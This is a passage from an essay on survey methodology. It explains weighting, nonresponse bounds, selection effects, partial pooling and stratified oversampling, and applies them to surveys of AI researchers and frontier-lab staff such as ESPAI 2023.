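Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted respondents who would provide the same precision. The industry weights above have a design effect of 1.05, so 2,778 respondents give the precision of about 2,640, a small loss. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted American users of AI assistants by age, education and industry. The design effect was 1.5, which left an effective sample of about 1,300 and made the margins of error about 22% wider than equal weights would have.

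Frontier-lab staff would need much larger weights to have a large influence on a survey's combined forecast. Suppose that 90 of ESPAI's respondents work at the labs. For the labs to count for a fifth of the forecast, each lab respondent would have to count as about six people, which would reduce the effective sample size to roughly 1,470.

Weighting wouldn't improve the estimate for the labs themselves, though it can give a small group more influence on a total. If all 90 lab respondents get the same weight, their average doesn't change, and its margin of error is still about ten points because there are still only 90 people's answers.

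### Who is still missing after weighting

Weighting responses by industry affiliation assumes that the industry staff who responded think like those who didn't. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) discusses this problem in election polls. Weights can correct for differences in response rates between demographic groups, but they can correct for differences within a group only if the pollster knows what distinguishes the people who respond less often and how common they are in the population.

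Weighting can even make the error worse. Suppose 40% of authors in every sector are worried about some risk. Academic respondents match that figure, but worried authors in industry are more likely to respond than their colleagues, so 70% of industry respondents report being worried. The unweighted result is 44.6%, about five points too high. Weighting industry up to its true share of authors raises the result to 47.1%, because it gives more weight to the least representative answers.

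People who were never on the author list pose a different problem. A survey team could weight its 90 lab authors to represent 5,000 technical staff, but it would have to assume that engineers who can't publish agree with colleagues who can. The survey responses provide no evidence for or against that assumption. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a similar limit. It recruited only people who knew of and used AI assistants, so its weighted estimates describe AI users, not all adults.

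Weights also require a rule for people who belong to two groups. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that 82.8% of respondents had an academic affiliation and 22.7% an industry one. These figures sum to 105.5%, so at least 5.5% of respondents, or about 130 of the 2,385 people analyzed, reported both. Counting them all as industry rather than academic would noticeably raise the industry share and change the weights.

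### Bounds that assume nothing

Another approach is to stop guessing what non-respondents think and calculate how much they could matter. If a share *r* of the people invited respond, and a share *s* of those respondents hold some view, the share among everyone invited must lie between

***r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)**

In ESPAI 2023, about 15% of invited authors responded, and 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If no non-respondents held that view, the share among all invited authors would be about 8.7% (15% × 57.8%), which is the lower bound. If all of them did, it would be about 93.7% (8.7% + 85%), which is the upper bound. The true share could lie anywhere between the two.

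The width of this range equals the nonresponse rate, so adding respondents doesn't narrow it unless a larger share of people respond. Dominitz and Manski propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error" that includes the uncertainty from nonresponse. They give the example of a 2024 *New York Times* poll that reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The newspaper reported a margin of 2.8 points, but their formula gives about 49 points if nothing is assumed about the people who didn't respond.

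For frontier-lab staff, the range is wider still, because it has to cover people who were never invited. If 90 of 5,000 staff respond and 52 of them hold a given view, the share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

These bounds are correct but too wide to guide anyone, because they allow for the implausible case in which all 15,681 people who did not respond to ESPAI would have given the same kind of answer. They do show that any narrower range depends on an assumption, which the survey team can then state. For example, if the share among non-respondents is within 20 points of the share among respondents, the range for all invited authors shrinks to 41–75%. Readers who disagree with the 20-point limit can substitute their own.

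### How strong the selection would have to be

It is often easier to judge a claim about who responds than one about what non-respondents think. If *s* is the share of respondents who hold a view and *t* is a possible true share, people who hold the view must respond more often than others by a factor of

**[*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)]**

The next table applies this to the 57.8% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

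| True share among invited authors | Response rate of people who hold the view | Response rate of others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 21% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 17% | 13% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 22% | 11% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 29% | 9% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 43% | 8% | 5.5 |

The true share would be 40% only if people who hold the view responded about twice as often as everyone else.

The forum commenter who found a threefold effect implausible would be surprised even by a twofold one. If opinions affected response rates as much as the biggest demographic differences did, about 1.5 to one in either direction, the true share would be between about 48% and 67%. AI Impacts also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, though Grace considers that figure unlikely. Even if it were right and all of those people would have answered below 5%,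 the share would fall only to about 53%, provided the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

The commenter's main critic replied that respondents probably earn less, are younger, and are more likely to know AI Impacts' earlier surveys, and that any of these could be correlated with different views. The critic also said the results didn't match what two computer science professors had heard from colleagues. Grace fairly asked why such impressions would be less biased than the survey, since people's colleagues aren't a random sample either. Still, the response check found that industry authors responded at roughly 60% of the rate of everyone else, a ratio of about 1.7, so an ordinary characteristic can produce a difference close to a factor of two.

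My reading of the table would be that a true share of 40% is possible but unlikely, and 20% is very hard to believe.

Selection can distort comparisons between groups less than it distorts the overall figures. If worried people respond twice as often as others both at the labs and in academia, the survey overstates worry in both groups, but the ratio between the two groups' odds of being worried (the share who are worried divided by the share who aren't) stays correct. If selection differs between the groups, however, the survey can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose 40% of each group is worried, and worried academics respond twice as often as other academics, while opinion has no effect on response at the labs. The survey would then report 57% in academia and 40% at the labs. Lab staff may have their own reasons for declining, such as confidentiality rules, so there is little reason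 to assume that selection works the same way in both places.

### Borrowing information from other groups

*Partial pooling* deals with the noise in small groups. It treats a group's result as partly signal and partly luck, and pulls it toward the overall average by an amount that depends on the group's size. In its simplest form,

**pooled estimate = *B* × group's result + (1 − *B*) × overall average**

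where

***B* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*² ÷ *n*)**

Here *n* is the group's size, *σ* is the spread of answers within it, and *τ* is how much true averages typically vary between groups. *B* rises from near zero for a tiny group, whose estimate is close to the overall average, to near one for a large group, whose estimate is close to its own result.

Suppose that 70% of the lab staff in a survey agree with a statement, compared with 50% of researchers overall.

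| Lab staff in the sample | Pooled estimate if groups typically differ by 5 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| 100 | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 400 | 66% | 69% | 70% |

With 20 people, the estimate depends heavily on *τ*, which the analyst has to either assume or estimate from the differences among several groups. A survey that divides people only into industry and academia has too few groups to estimate *τ* with confidence.

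The method also assumes that, before seeing the answers, the analyst has no particular reason to expect one group to differ from the others. That is reasonable for, say, a dozen subfields of machine learning, but doubtful for frontier labs, which are studied separately because their staff see unreleased models. If those staff really are unusual, pooling them with academics will hide some of the difference. Pooling five labs toward the average for all labs is easier to defend. The estimate for a lab with eight respondents would then draw on answers from other labs instead of universities, and two or three unusual answers would not be enough to rank that lab first.

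Partial pooling can't correct for who responded. If the 20 lab researchers are mostly the worried ones, pulling their average toward the overall average may bring it closer to the truth, but only by luck.

### A survey designed around the labs

One proposal in the forum discussion was to invite a random sample of 4,000 authors and pay each respondent $100. If that doubled the response rate to 30%, it would produce 1,200 responses for $120,000, with less room for nonresponse bias. But the responses would probably include fewer lab staff. If lab staff are 5% of the list, about 200 would be invited and 60 would respond, compared with perhaps 90 in ESPAI 2023.

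A *stratified* survey avoids this by dividing the list into groups, or strata, and deciding how many people to invite from each before sending invitations. The strata here could be frontier labs (named in advance), other companies, universities and everything else. The team would then *oversample* the labs by inviting a larger share of their staff than of the other groups.

Oversampling lab staff makes the overall results only slightly less precise. If a survey had 200 lab respondents and 2,000 others, while the labs' true share was 5%, each lab respondent would count as about 0.55 of a person in the combined figure. The design effect would be 1.02, meaning that weighting would raise the variance by about 2%. Collecting too many answers from a small group and weighting them down loses much less precision than collecting too few and weighting them up.

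Getting 200 answers from lab staff would take 2,000 invitations at a 10% response rate. Two other recent surveys had lower rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which emailed authors from top machine learning conferences, got answers from 6.2% of those who received the invitation. Karger and colleagues sent roughly 2,200 invitations to AI industry staff, and 30 people, or about 1.4%, completed the survey.

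| Lab answers | Gap they can usually detect | Invitations at 10% | At 6.2% | At 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 20 points | 500 | About 810 | About 3,600 |
| 200 | About 10 points | 2,000 | About 3,200 | About 14,300 |

The lowest rate is probably too pessimistic for a short questionnaire, because Karger and colleagues' survey took eight hours on average. They paid $100 an hour, but most people still didn't take part.

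Even at 10%, the author list has too few lab staff. It plausibly contained between 370 and 1,850 in 2023, and ESPAI already invited all of them whose addresses worked. If the list has 900, the team needs to find about 1,100 more elsewhere. Inviting every identifiable lab author would help a survey like that of O'Donovan and colleagues, who wrote to only 60% of their list.

Karger and colleagues show one way to find industry staff whom conference-based surveys miss. They identified companies by the computing power used to train their models, by scores on a public leaderboard and by fundraising, and then randomly sampled research and engineering staff within each company. When they needed more names, they used the contributors credited in documents about particular models, as well as LinkedIn and Crunchbase, a business database. These sources can include engineers who have never published a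 conference paper, but they miss people with no public profile, and at some companies Karger and colleagues couldn't find enough contacts. Referrals could add a few more people, although those respondents should stay in a separate category because their chance of selection is unknown.

Recording where each name came from would also allow a comparison between lab staff who publish and those who don't, which surveys of authors can't provide. Suppose 60% of 100 publishing staff hold a view, compared with 40% of 100 non-publishing staff. If 900 of the labs' 5,000 staff publish, the weighted estimate for all staff is about 44%, while a simple average gives 50%. If the labs employ 10,000 people and the number who publish is still 900, the estimate is about 42%. A rough headcount is therefore good enough, though the estimate still depends on the 100 non-publishers being fairly typical.

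### Getting more out of each answer

Even with 200 respondents, ESPAI's question routing would yield only about 120 usable HLMI forecasts, and 18 people would see any particular task. The survey should therefore ask every lab respondent the same few core questions, perhaps one on timelines, one on automating AI research and one on extreme risks. Academics should get these questions at the same point in the survey, since earlier questions can affect later answers. If a question has two framings, the software should split each stratum evenly between them instead of leaving the split to chance.

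AI Impacts preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, so setting the main comparisons in advance would mostly mean adding to the preregistration the lab comparison, the list of companies and the smallest gap that would matter.

Anonymity is harder to protect. The survey software could attach a stratum to each invitation so that nobody has to name an employer, but respondents should know that it does. The team could delete the link between names and answers once it has sent the payments, and leave the lab label out of the public data file. It would also have to avoid publishing averages that reveal a small group's average by subtraction. If it published one average for all 424 industry respondents and another for the 415 who don't work at a certain lab, anyone could work out the average for the remaining nine.

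Some obstacles are outside the team's control. A lab could tell its staff not to respond, or its email system could treat 500 similar messages from a stranger as an attack. Asking the labs for permission might solve both problems, but it would give them a chance to influence who takes part. 2,000 invitations could also reach 40% of the labs' technical staff, so if several research groups ran such surveys every year, staff would soon tire of them.

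### What to publish about a subgroup

Readers can judge a subgroup result only if they know how many people it describes and how those people got into the survey. A commenter on ESPAI's 2023 results complained that the response rate didn't appear until about page 20 of the preprint. Response rates for subgroups are usually not reported, and Grace and colleagues also give no group sizes for their sector medians.

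A useful report on lab staff would name the companies and job types it covers and state how it classified people with two employers. It would give separate counts for authors and non-authors of how many people were found, invited and reached, and how many answered. Each result would include the number of people who answered that question, because routing and skipped questions make the total misleading. The report would show the spread of answers as well as the median, and give weighted and unweighted figures side by side.

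None of this requires publishing individual answers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* released aggregated ratings and withheld anything that identified a participant.
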